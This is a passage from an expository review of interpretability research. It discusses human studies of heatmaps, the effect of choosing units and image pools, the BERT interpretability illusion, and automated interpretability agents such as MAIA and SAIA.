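The distinction task asked people to compare. They saw one photograph with four explanations, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the model had been right, the four classes were its top four. When it had been wrong, they were its top three and the true class. For the two heatmap methods, participants also had to say which class the model had predicted. The table gives the results without class names:

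| Method and images | Model right: picked the correct class | Model wrong: picked the correct class | Model wrong: identified its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 54.5% | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 33.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
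| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% |

Heatmaps did help here. With Grad-CAM, people who could not name the bird found the correct species 71% of the time when the model was right. Some of this success may have come from brightness alone. The researchers scaled the heatmaps of the different classes together, so a class with more evidence could have a visibly stronger map. A viewer who picked the strongest map would often pick the model's prediction, which is the correct species only when the model is right. When the model was wrong, viewers still identified its prediction 54% of the time but found the true species only 26% of the time, no better than guessing.

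Heatmaps can be faithful even if they score low on wrong predictions. A heatmap is supposed to explain the model's output, so a faithful one for a wrong prediction shows what caused the mistake. Viewers would need further knowledge, such as what a particular warbler looks like, to recognise the mistake. The heatmaps are therefore less useful to people without that knowledge.

Participants in *HIVE* rated their understanding of the methods at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and lowered it to 3.5 when they learned their scores. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

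On ImageNet, showing viewers the class names lowered Grad-CAM's score from 51.2% to 49.2% for right predictions and from 30.0% to 27.2% for wrong ones. The researchers suggest that names may strengthen viewers' expectations, because someone who reads "tripod" will look for a heatmap that highlights the tripod, but the drops are too small to support this explanation. In the 2021 version of the study, names raised Grad-CAM's overall score from 27.8% to 45.4% and lowered BagNet's from 42.0% to 32.0%, so the effect of class names is still unclear.

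### Captions on cabs and cucumbers

HIVE tested whether people could spot the model's errors. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested whether people could tell from heatmaps what a model relies on. (This is a different Kim from HIVE's first author.) To create a case where the answer was roughly known, they wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In one training set, every caption named the object in the picture. In others, some or all of the captions were random words. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

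To find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it had been using the picture. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture, whatever captions they had trained with.

Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then judged heatmaps from two of the networks, one trained with accurate captions and one with random captions. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task they looked at four pictures with their heatmaps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and stated how confident they were.

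Viewers identified the more important of the two from the heatmaps only 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. For cabs and the network trained with accurate captions, they wrongly thought the caption mattered more. One possible reason is that lettering has sharp outlines, which the edge-detector control described earlier suggests might stand out in a heatmap. Viewers gave about the same share of right and wrong answers with high confidence, so their confidence did not indicate whether they had read a heatmap correctly. Whenever one of the two methods led viewers to the right answer, the other did not, so a researcher could have supported either conclusion by publishing only one method's heatmaps.

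The experiment collected only 300 judgements, six from each of 50 people, so the true rate could well be a few points above 52%. The researchers were also promoting a rival method, TCAV, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example pictures. They showed that TCAV's scores tracked the known answer but did not test whether people could read those scores correctly. The experiment is therefore evidence against the two heatmap methods, but it does not show that people would do better with TCAV.

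### Researchers and developers

Specialists may be no harder to mislead than paid online workers, who know little about machine learning. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) describe their own experience of preparing text heatmaps, which highlight the words that contributed most to a language model's answer to a question. They considered a heatmap good when it highlighted the words they would have chosen themselves, and were "disappointed and frustrated" when it did not. They call this explanation confirmation bias.

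The researchers admitted this preference but did not measure it. A decision they made at the same stage shows how such a preference can shape what others see. People asked to highlight the relevant words had marked about 15 on average, so the researchers displayed only the 15 highest-scoring words of each machine heatmap, hoping to make it look more human. They had a sensible reason, since maps with highlights scattered over a whole paragraph are hard to read, but the cut also removed some of the evidence that the model used the text differently from a person.

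Their main experiment, unlike HIVE, included groups that received no explanation. Each of 136 people judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Across all groups, participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. On the questions used for heatmaps, people without an explanation judged 79% of the answers correctly, compared with 81% for those shown Integrated Gradients and about 72% for those shown either a version of LRP or highlights made by people. None of these differences was statistically significant. People evidently accept many wrong answers even without an explanation, which supports the less striking interpretation of HIVE's numbers, although this task used text instead of images.

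In the same experiment, people who trusted the model more did worse (a correlation of −0.38). Half of the model's answers were wrong, so distrusting it was bound to help. Pafla and colleagues also cite a review that found only nine suitable studies among hundreds and reported no significant gain in accuracy when people received explanations as well as the AI's answer. Their own study was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

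One danger for developers is stopping too soon. *How Can Explainability Methods Be Used to Support Bug Identification in Computer Vision Models?* (Balayn et al., 2022) studied developers who were looking for faults in image classifiers and found that some stopped after a few examples. If those few heatmaps looked plausible, the developers would have had no reason to check more, and could have missed a shortcut like the photographer's tag if it appeared only in later pictures.

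### Semantic match: writing the hypothesis first

Suppose a doctor sees a heatmap that highlights fat in a patient's liver. She knows that fatty liver is a disease and concludes that the model has learned to detect it. Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, use this example to explain why a heatmap that agrees with a person's concept is not yet evidence that the model has the concept. Their remedy is to state the expectation before looking and then test it over many images:

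1. Write a hypothesis of the form "if A, then B". A says which images it covers and B says what their explanations should look like. For example: if a photograph contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the attribution falls within the rectangle around the crossing.
2. Compute the explanation of every image that satisfies A.
3. Calculate the hypothesis's validity, which is the share of these explanations that satisfy B.
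4. Define a distance between explanations that ignores everything irrelevant to the hypothesis. Here it could be the difference between two images' shares of attribution on the crossing.
5. Take an explanation that satisfies the hypothesis as a reference, and find the median distance of all the explanations from it, counting the reference itself as zero. Repeat this with other references.
6. Check whether the distance separates the images that satisfy the hypothesis from those that do not. The measure for this is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image that satisfies the hypothesis lies closer to the reference than one that does not.

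Validity alone can hide large differences between models, because it counts a near miss and a complete failure the same. Suppose a model places 85, 82, 78, 76 and 75% of its attribution on the crossing in five photographs. Two of the five reach 80%, so validity is 40%. Another model with 85, 82, 30, 20 and 5% has the same validity. With the 82% photograph as the reference, the median distance is 4 points for the first model and 52 for the second. The median can also miss a problem, since it may stay small even if nearly half the images have attributions very different from the reference. A shortcut like the horse tag, which appeared on a fifth of the pictures, might not affect the median.

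Cinà and colleagues tried the procedure on artificial pictures of coloured shapes. A network classified the one red shape as big or small compared with the others, and was right on 91.5% of 200 test images. They explained its predictions with SHAP, a method that estimates each input's contribution to the output. One hypothesis was that at least 10% of the attribution would fall on the red shape, but its share was generally small.

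Cinà and colleagues then rewrote the hypothesis to include the biggest and smallest shapes, which also determine the right answer. The three shapes together usually received less than half of the attribution. They concluded that the network relied on spurious correlations, using features that happen to accompany the right answer but don't determine it.

They would hardly have reached that conclusion from a gallery of good heatmaps. But they wrote the second hypothesis after seeing the first results, and they describe no separate set of images for testing it. Nor did they alter the background to see whether the predictions changed, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut out the photographer's tag. In a second experiment, a network that detected vehicles in photographs did place much of its attribution on the vehicles. But they did not correct this share for the size of the vehicle,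 and almost any heatmap will place a large share on a bus that fills most of the picture.

Semantic match also assumes that the heatmap is faithful to the model, as the researchers acknowledge. If a heatmap method mostly traces outlines, a hypothesis about its heatmaps can pass on thousands of images and still reveal nothing about the model. The procedure does prevent people from changing their expectations after the fact, so someone who has written "at least 80% on the crossing" cannot later decide that the pedestrian's shoes mattered instead.

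### Blinding the raters

Some properties, such as whether a set of heatmaps is clear enough to work with, have no formula and need a person's judgement. Blinding withholds information that could sway the raters. A rater who knows which heatmaps come from her own method may score them generously, and one who knows that a prediction was right may look harder for a sensible reason for it.

The studies above used parts of this approach. Participants in HIVE did not know which predictions were right, and they saw the four heatmaps in random order. Pafla and colleagues told participants that an AI had produced all the explanations, including those that people had written or highlighted, and revealed the truth afterwards. Participants rated the human highlights above those from Integrated Gradients for right answers but not for wrong ones. A preference for human authors cannot explain this result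 because of the blinding.

A colleague could label each heatmap with a code, shuffle the heatmaps from different methods together, and keep the key to the codes until the ratings are complete. The set should include heatmaps for wrong predictions and, as a control, heatmaps from a network with random weights.

It is hard to blind raters completely to the method. Grad-CAM produces soft blobs and guided backpropagation produces fine lines, so an experienced rater will recognise both immediately. Reducing all the maps to the same coarse grid would disguise them but would also discard detail that one method may have got right. Blinding raters to correctness is also limited, because a rater who sees a bird will expect its beak to matter even if the class name is hidden. The rater therefore also needs a hypothesis written in advance or, as in the caption experiment, a case where someone already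 knows what the model uses.

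## Hand-picked and randomly drawn units compared

Researchers can test an explanation of a unit by asking people to predict the unit's activation and then measuring it, whereas a heatmap usually has no correct answer to compare it with. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They included both units singled out as interpretable and units drawn at random, so the experiment also tested hand-picking directly.

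### The forced-choice task

The network was Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet, which Olah and colleagues had also used for their feature visualisations. Each unit was a feature map, and its activation was the average over the map's grid.

In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated a unit strongly, and the other side showed nine that activated it very weakly. Two photographs, the query images, appeared in the middle. One activated the unit strongly and the other very weakly, and the participant had to pick the strong one. The screen then showed the right answer.

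The reference images were either synthetic (feature visualisations made with Olah and colleagues' method) or natural (ImageNet photographs). A third condition had no reference images, a control that HIVE did not have.

Ten people familiar with this type of network took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones (photographs). Without references they scored close to 50%, the rate for guessing. They were also more confident with natural references and gave correct answers 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the natural references only as a simple baseline.

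A second experiment used 80 randomly drawn units and 23 people, 13 of them laypeople. With the same layout of reference images, the scores were 72% for synthetic images and 91% for natural ones. With a single strongly activating reference image, they fell to 64% and 73%. Experts did not do significantly better than laypeople.

These scores measure how useful the references are for one kind of prediction, and a participant can succeed without knowing what the unit detects. Some participants worked by elimination, choosing the other query image when one clearly resembled the weakly activating references. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the correct image.

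### Nine hand-picked units and 36 random ones

Borowski and colleagues wanted to know whether the units shown in publications are representative, a concern they trace to the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte. Seven of their nine hand-picked units came from an overview in the appendix to *Feature Visualization*, which has a few examples from each layer, some with labels such as "Bookshelves". The overview had no suitable unit for the last two parts of the network, so Borowski and colleagues chose the other two units themselves.

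The researchers drew the other 36 units at random, one from every branch of every module in Inception V1. The network has nine modules, each of which passes its input through four parallel branches. Three of the branches use filters of different sizes, and the fourth begins with pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

All nine hand-picked units came from the pooling branch, one per module. The two groups were therefore matched for depth in the network but not for branch, since three quarters of the random units came from other branches. This mismatch could hide an advantage of hand-picking if pooling units are harder to recognise than the others, or create an apparent one if they are easier. Comparing the hand-picked units with only the nine random pooling units would remove the mismatch but leave very little data.

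Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units. Borowski and colleagues tested the difference separately for natural and synthetic reference images, using a test that ranks the ten participants' individual differences by size. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if hand-picking had no effect, was .59 for natural references and .18 for synthetic ones, both well above the usual threshold of .05. But when they pooled the two kinds of reference in an analysis of variance, they found an effect (F(1,9) = 6.14, p = .035). They report this result in the appendix, where they conclude that the effect is small if it exists at all. In the main text, they report only the separate tests and describe the issue as minor.

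### What ten participants can rule out

The experiment rules out the most pessimistic view, that only a few units are interpretable. Participants scored 82% overall with synthetic references, so even if they had got every hand-picked unit right, they would still have needed about 77% on the random ones. Scores were also well above chance in the second experiment, which had no hand-picked units.

It is much less informative about moderate effects. Each participant judged only nine hand-picked units with each kind of reference, so a single answer changed the score by 11 percentage points. Suppose the true success rate is 82% in both groups and answers vary only by chance. The standard error of one participant's difference is then

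√(0.82 × 0.18 × (1/9 + 1/36)) ≈ 0.14

and for the average of ten participants it is about 0.045, or 4.5 points. A test with this much noise would miss a true advantage of ten points about half the time, so a p-value of .18 is weak evidence that hand-picking makes no difference. With natural references there was hardly any room for an advantage. A perfect score on the hand-picked units would have left the random ones at 90%.

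The pooled result is imprecise too. An F-value of 6.14 with ten participants implies a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 191% of the observed difference. If that difference was five points, the interval would run from about half a point to almost ten. Borowski and colleagues also tested the same question three times, and a standard correction would lower the significance threshold to .017, which the pooled result does not meet.

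More participants would reduce this uncertainty, but they would still be judging the same nine hand-picked units. For one of these, which Borowski and colleagues had chosen themselves, participants gave ten correct answers out of ten with each kind of reference. Replacing it with a unit that people got right 82% of the time would lower the hand-picked group's synthetic score by two points. A firm estimate of the effect of hand-picking therefore requires many more hand-picked units, preferably chosen by several people who have not seen the results.

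### Query images from the extremes

Borowski and colleagues made the task easy to find out the most that people could learn from the references. They ranked the 50,000 photographs of ImageNet's validation set by how strongly each activated the unit. In trials with nine references a side, the strong query image ranked between 91st and 110th, and the weak one was among the bottom 20. Nearly all the photographs rank between these extremes, where the researchers warned that their results might not hold.

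In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared models of different sizes. They drew 84 units at random from each model and had about 30 people judge each unit. For two of the models, they made the task harder by repeating the experiment with less extreme query images and the same references.

Scores dropped sharply when the query images were moved to the 99th percentile. With synthetic references they fell almost to chance, although a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. With natural references they fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The distribution of activations had a single hump that tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme images. This weakens the objection that it is unfair to test people on images unlike the references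 because a unit could respond to one thing at its peak and to another at moderate levels.

Units that people predicted well in the easy task did not necessarily stay predictable in the harder one. A researcher who picks a unit because its strongest images share an obvious theme may therefore know little about how it responds to other photographs. The small difference that Borowski and colleagues found between hand-picked and random units applies only to the easy task and does not show how large the difference would be for ordinary images.

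### Choosing units and choosing images

Hand-picking units mainly affects claims about the network as a whole. The explanations of eight clear units in a figure may all be correct even if most of the network is much harder to understand. Hand-picking images can also make the explanation of a single unit wrong. One unit in *Feature Visualization* responded to fur texture, and a researcher who showed the dogs but left out the spoon would make it look like a dog detector.

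Drawing a fair sample of units is also easier than drawing a fair sample of images, because there is no complete list of the photographs a model might receive. GoogLeNet has roughly seven thousand units, so a researcher can draw from a complete list or print them all. The sampling rule still matters, because networks of this type usually have more units in their later layers. Zimmermann and colleagues drew a layer first and then a unit within it, so that the later layers would not dominate their sample.

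Borowski and colleagues varied how they chose the units, but they always chose the photographs by activation and showed participants no heatmaps. Their experiment therefore does not show how much a researcher can make a heatmap method seem better by choosing favourable photographs.

### Selecting units with an automatic score

A stronger test of unit selection became possible in 2024, when Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program. It uses an existing measure of how similar two pictures look to people. For a query image q and a set of reference images E, let s(q, E) be the average similarity between q and the images in E. The program estimates the probability of a correct choice as

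p = σ(α · {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strong and weak query images, and E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating references. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant fitted to human scores for 5% of the units in an earlier experiment. If both query images fit the references equally well, p is 0.5. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

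These scores correlated at 0.80 with human scores for the same units. The human scores contain random error, so even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82.

The researchers then used the program to select units before testing them on people. From each of two networks, GoogLeNet and the newer ResNet-50, they took the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. For GoogLeNet, the program predicted average success rates of 99% for the highest-scoring units and 63% for the lowest. The 236 participants did significantly better on the easiest units than earlier participants had done on random ones, and significantly worse on the hardest. Their scores were close to the predictions.

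Borowski and colleagues had also tested GoogLeNet, so the small difference they found does not mean that its units are all about equally interpretable. They picked units that looked clear to someone browsing visualisations, while the program searched nearly the whole network for the extremes. Each group of 42 is less than 1% of GoogLeNet's units, and a person choosing examples for a figure would probably select less effectively. But a figure that shows only clear units still leaves out the hard ones, and people may do little better than guess on those, even with natural references and extreme query images.

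### Networks with misleading visualisations

All these experiments take the pictures as given and ask what people can learn from them. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualisation can be completely unrelated to what a unit does with photographs. They altered Inception V1 by adding a small circuit. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. A small classifier outputs E = 1 if the input is a photograph and E = 0 if it is a synthetic image or one of the noisy stages on the way to it. The circuit computes

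B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F + kE − k)

A = B + C

where k is a number larger than any activation of the two units. For a photograph, B is zero and A equals F, so the new unit A responds to feathers. While someone is generating a visualisation, C is zero and A equals D, so the result is a picture of a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues altered the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet changed only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa.

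Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, about ten times as strongly in Borowski and colleagues' experiment. An added unit can therefore stay inactive for every photograph and respond only during visualisation. In one layer of ResNet-50, the method made the visualisations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

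Drawing units at random would not expose either alteration. Every unit in the layer has a misleading picture, so a random sample would be as misleading as a hand-picked one.

Geirhos and colleagues do not expect such tampering to be common, so they also checked an unaltered Inception V1. For ten classes, they compared how the network's layers responded to photographs of a class and to visualisations of that class's output unit. On their scale, 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes. The similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose after that. Differences in colour and texture between synthetic images and photographs could explain low scores in the early layers, but the low scores extended into layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects.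 The check covered only output units, whereas Borowski and colleagues had tested units inside the network.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what a visualisation can guarantee. At best, it shows the images that activate a unit most and least, and the activation for each. Many different functions share the same extremes, so without further knowledge of the unit, no rule for predicting its activation on other images can guarantee a smaller maximum error than always guessing the midpoint of the two extreme activations.

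This does not contradict the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, because the proof concerns the worst case and people may do well on the units that training produces. The participants in that study also had an easier task, because they only had to tell two extreme photographs apart.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses about a unit but not to confirm them, and always combining the visualisations with other methods, including photographs from a dataset. Photographs that strongly activate a unit pass the team's similarity check almost by definition. However, someone could still build a network in which these photographs mislead researchers, and even in a network that was not built to mislead, the highest-ranking photographs depend on the collection a researcher searches.

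## How the image pool changes the explanation

A rule such as "show the nine photographs that activate this unit most" stops a researcher from picking flattering photographs, but someone still has to choose the image pool, the collection to search. If the pool contains hardly any horses, no automatic rule will reveal that a unit responds to horses.

### One scene classifier, two probe datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how the image pool affects concept-based explanations, which describe a model using named concepts such as "bed" or "sky". These explanations require a probe dataset, a set of images that people have labelled with the concepts. Researchers run the trained model on these images and look for links between its responses and the labels. Few image sets have such labels, so researchers tend to use whichever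 one is available.

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained a single network, a ResNet18 that had learned to name 365 kinds of scene from a collection called Places365. They explained it once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with PASCAL (10,103 images). The simplest of their three methods predicts the network's output from a weighted sum of the concept labels, and the concepts with the largest weights form the explanation. They drew ten kinds of scene at random to compare the results. The table gives every third one in alphabetical order:

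| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with PASCAL |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bow window | windowpane, seat, cushion, wall, heater | windowpane, tree, shelves, curtain, cup |
| Indoor garage | bicycle, brush, car, tank, ladder | bicycle, vending machine, tire, motorbike, floor |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

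Network dissection, or NetDissect, labels single units. It compares the areas where a unit is highly active with the labelled outlines of each concept, dividing the area they share by the total area that either covers. The concept with the highest ratio becomes the unit's label. With both ADE20k and PASCAL, 123 units had a label above the usual minimum ratio of 0.04. Ramaswamy and colleagues report very different labels for roughly half of these units, giving the number as 60 in their main text and 69 in their appendix. Unit 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k (0.069) and a horse detector with PASCAL (0.171), while unit 386 was labelled a bus detector with both.

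Both labels would be right if a unit responded to horses and pool tables alike. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units reached the minimum for both concepts. But the check is weak for rare concepts, because NetDissect adds up the areas over many images. Suppose a unit is highly active over 100,000 pixels of a dataset in which pool tables cover only 2,000. Even if the unit responds to all 2,000, the ratio is 0.02 and pool tables fall below the minimum.

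They also tested TCAV, the method that the earlier caption experiment was used to promote. TCAV represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space that separates images with the concept from images without it. For 32 concepts, they compared the direction learned from ADE20k with the one learned from PASCAL. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.08. Yet each direction detected its concept well within its own dataset. In a layer with 512 units, many directions can separate the same images, so the two directions might still classify most new photographs the same way. But TCAV's scores measure sensitivity along the chosen direction, so a different direction can give a different score.

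Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the datasets do. Dogs appear in 12% of PASCAL's images (about 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k's (about 100). PASCAL's bedroom images are often close views of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The researchers did not compare explanations from two random halves of one dataset, which would have shown how much the results vary by chance. The two datasets also use somewhat different labels. It is therefore unclear how much of the change comes from the pictures themselves. The experiment also covered only one scene classifier.

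Another of their experiments shows how much of a model an image pool can capture at best. They kept everything the network had learned except its last layer, then retrained that layer on the probe dataset to reproduce the network's predictions. The copy matched the original 75.7% of the time with ADE20k and only 63.7% with PASCAL. An explanation that uses only concept labels has less information than this copy, so it will probably match the original even less often.

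An explanation can also only use concepts that someone has labelled. One method explained "bathroom" using the concepts toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. When Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise these concepts, all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself, which makes it doubtful that the network recognises bathrooms by first recognising these objects. Adding more labels makes it harder for people to spot the concepts in a picture. They found 72% of those present when they had 8 to check, but 57% when they had 32.

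Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. This suits a researcher who wants to know what the model learned from that data. Someone who plans to use the model on other kinds of photographs also needs a probe dataset that resembles those photographs.

### Top-activating examples

Researchers can also explain a unit without labels, by looking for a common theme in its top-activating examples, the images in a pool that activate it most. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the insides of networks, calls this perhaps the simplest way to use a dataset to characterise a neuron, and warns that the diversity of the examples limits all such methods.

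Suppose a unit's activation reaches 10 for dogs and 8 for car wheels. In a pool with a thousand dogs, the nine images that activate it most will probably all show dogs. In a pool of street scenes without dogs, they will show wheels. Both sets accurately show what activates the unit most in their pools, but a viewer who saw only one set would miss the unit's response to the other object.

### A neuron in BERT with several meanings

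The clearest demonstration of this problem uses text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studies a language model that represents each sentence by 768 numbers, and treats each number as the activation of a neuron. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer differed between datasets. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with a date and described historical events. In a sample of sentences from novels, the top ones described people pulling things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

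Someone who had seen only the Quora questions could reasonably have called neuron 221 a song-title neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections they used, so neuron 221 was not a rare exception.

They also included the control that a gallery of top examples lacks. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were top-activating or random, and two people judged each set:

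| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The sentences that most activated a random direction (an arbitrary weighted combination of neurons) looked as meaningful as those that most activated a real neuron. A clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore not evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the theme. The patterns were still at least partly real, since they were far more common among top-activating sentences than among random ones.

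Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes for the illusion:

- **The datasets are narrow.** Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest sentences in a given direction therefore come from a different region for each collection.
- **Similar sentences lie close together.** The top ten for a direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a subject even if the direction itself has nothing to do with it.
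- **Annotators see patterns that may not exist.** One of the six annotators reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" distinguishes three kinds of concept to explain how a pattern can hold in one dataset and fail in another. A *global* concept becomes more common as you move in a certain direction from any starting point. A *dataset-level* concept does so only within the region that one dataset occupies. A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no associated direction.

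They looked for concepts with a direction by counting words. They sorted each collection by a neuron's activation, divided it into five equal groups and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. It happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still much more than chance, since four independent collections would all pass about once in 13 million tries, so BERT does seem to have some global directions. But the words that most often changed steadily across the four collections were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "that", which an annotator reading ten sentences would hardly notice.

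The annotators judged only five to twelve sets of each kind from each collection, so the percentages are rough. Units in image models may also behave more consistently than BERT's neurons, but the changed NetDissect labels suggest that these units can have the same problem. The experiments with people in the previous section do not rule it out, because Borowski and colleagues took both their natural reference images and their query images from ImageNet. A participant could therefore score well by spotting a theme that holds only in ImageNet.

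### Checking a description against random images

Researchers now often explain features found by a sparse autoencoder rather than single units. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary, which often has thousands of entries. That is too many to study by eye, so programs increasingly write the descriptions.

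*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), which studies features that respond to pictures with text, checks feature descriptions against random examples. A language model writes a one-sentence description based on up to five top-activating examples, then judges whether the description fits unseen activating examples and random examples. The resulting F1 score is high if the description fits most of the activating examples and few of the random ones. In early results, adding heatmaps to the pictures raised this score by about 0.2.

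Testing on random pictures catches descriptions that would fit almost anything, but a description that passes can still be much too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to zebras and the program describes it as "animals". If one random picture in twenty contains an animal, the description is right for every zebra picture and 95% of the random ones. With equal numbers of each, its F1 score is about 0.98 out of 1. Pictures of horses would be a better test than random ones. If all the pictures come from the same collection, the test also can't show what the feature responds to outside that collection.

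### Programs that make their own test images

One way around a fixed pool is to create images that it lacks. MAIA, a program from Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, does this with GPT-4V, a model that handles both text and images. It writes and runs small computer programs in a loop:

1. It usually begins with the 15 images from ImageNet's validation set that activate the unit most.
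2. It forms a hypothesis, for example that the unit responds to bow ties.
3. It generates or edits images to test the hypothesis. It might put a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or replace a bow tie with a plain shirt.
4. It measures the unit's activation for the new images.
5. It revises the hypothesis and repeats the process until it settles on a description.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 randomly drawn units from each of three networks. They used its descriptions to generate images that should activate a unit strongly and others that should not. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than those of MILAN, an earlier program that describes a fixed set of top-activating images. They often did about as well as descriptions by human experts. MAIA did worse without its top-activating examples or without the ability to generate images.

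The best evidence that new images help comes from a network trained on pictures of four dog breeds, in which each breed usually appeared against one kind of background. The network was right 73.1% of the time on test pictures that paired breeds and backgrounds differently. MAIA received only top-activating images with the original pairings, but it could generate others, and it chose 22 units that seemed to respond to the dog itself. A classifier using just those units reached 83.7%. Selecting units from descriptions of the fixed images gave 78.6% with MILAN and 69.0% with GPT-4V. This is only one artificial dataset, but it tests whether the descriptions are useful for a task on pictures outside the original pool.

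Automating the loop does not remove confirmation bias. MIT CSAIL, which built MAIA, acknowledges in *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* that the program sometimes wrongly confirms its first hypothesis or draws a conclusion from very little evidence. To reduce the bias, MAIA can have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the results without being shown the earlier experiments, much like blinding a human rater. Rott Shaham and colleagues still found that a person had to watch for confirmation bias and small samples. The image tools also sometimes fail, for instance by drawing a flag on a flagpole that should be bare, and an unnoticed failure spoils the experiment.

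A follow-up paper, *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025), added a compulsory check. Once the agent, SAIA, reaches a conclusion, another copy of the language model writes prompts for two sets of images, one showing the object with the attribute that the classifier supposedly relies on and one showing it without. If the classifier's scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA starts again, for up to ten rounds.

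Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 classifiers they had built to rely on a known attribute, such as a beach behind a bird. When the reliance was strong, a language model given the known answers rated SAIA's conclusions above those of rival methods about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. SAIA's own type of check also showed a clear advantage, but SAIA revises its conclusions until they pass such a check, so this test favours it.

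SAIA did worse when the attribute ran against common associations, for example when a detector responded to aprons only if men wore them. Li and colleagues think that the language model's learned associations limit the hypotheses it generates and may cause confirmation bias. SAIA can also stop too early, after the first successful hypothesis. Of five classifiers that responded to either of two attributes, it identified both attributes in only one.

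Razgar describes a similar agent, AIM (Automated Interpretability Modelling), which examines features from a sparse autoencoder and usually starts with only the top five images. He says people must check it for confirmation bias and inadequate samples. He reports better results than MAIA's, but this single-author web paper is weak evidence. Its comparison figures for the dog-breed experiment match those of Rott Shaham and colleagues to three decimal places, although Razgar names a different network.

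Cost also limits these agents. *AnyBottle* (2026) calls MAIA impractical for the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder and affordable only once a handful remain. Anyone who uses an agent this way must first select the features, which raises the sampling questions from the previous section again.

### Select, hypothesise, verify

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still uses generated test images but reduces computation by dropping the open-ended loop. The paper applies this procedure to units in the layer before a network's output.

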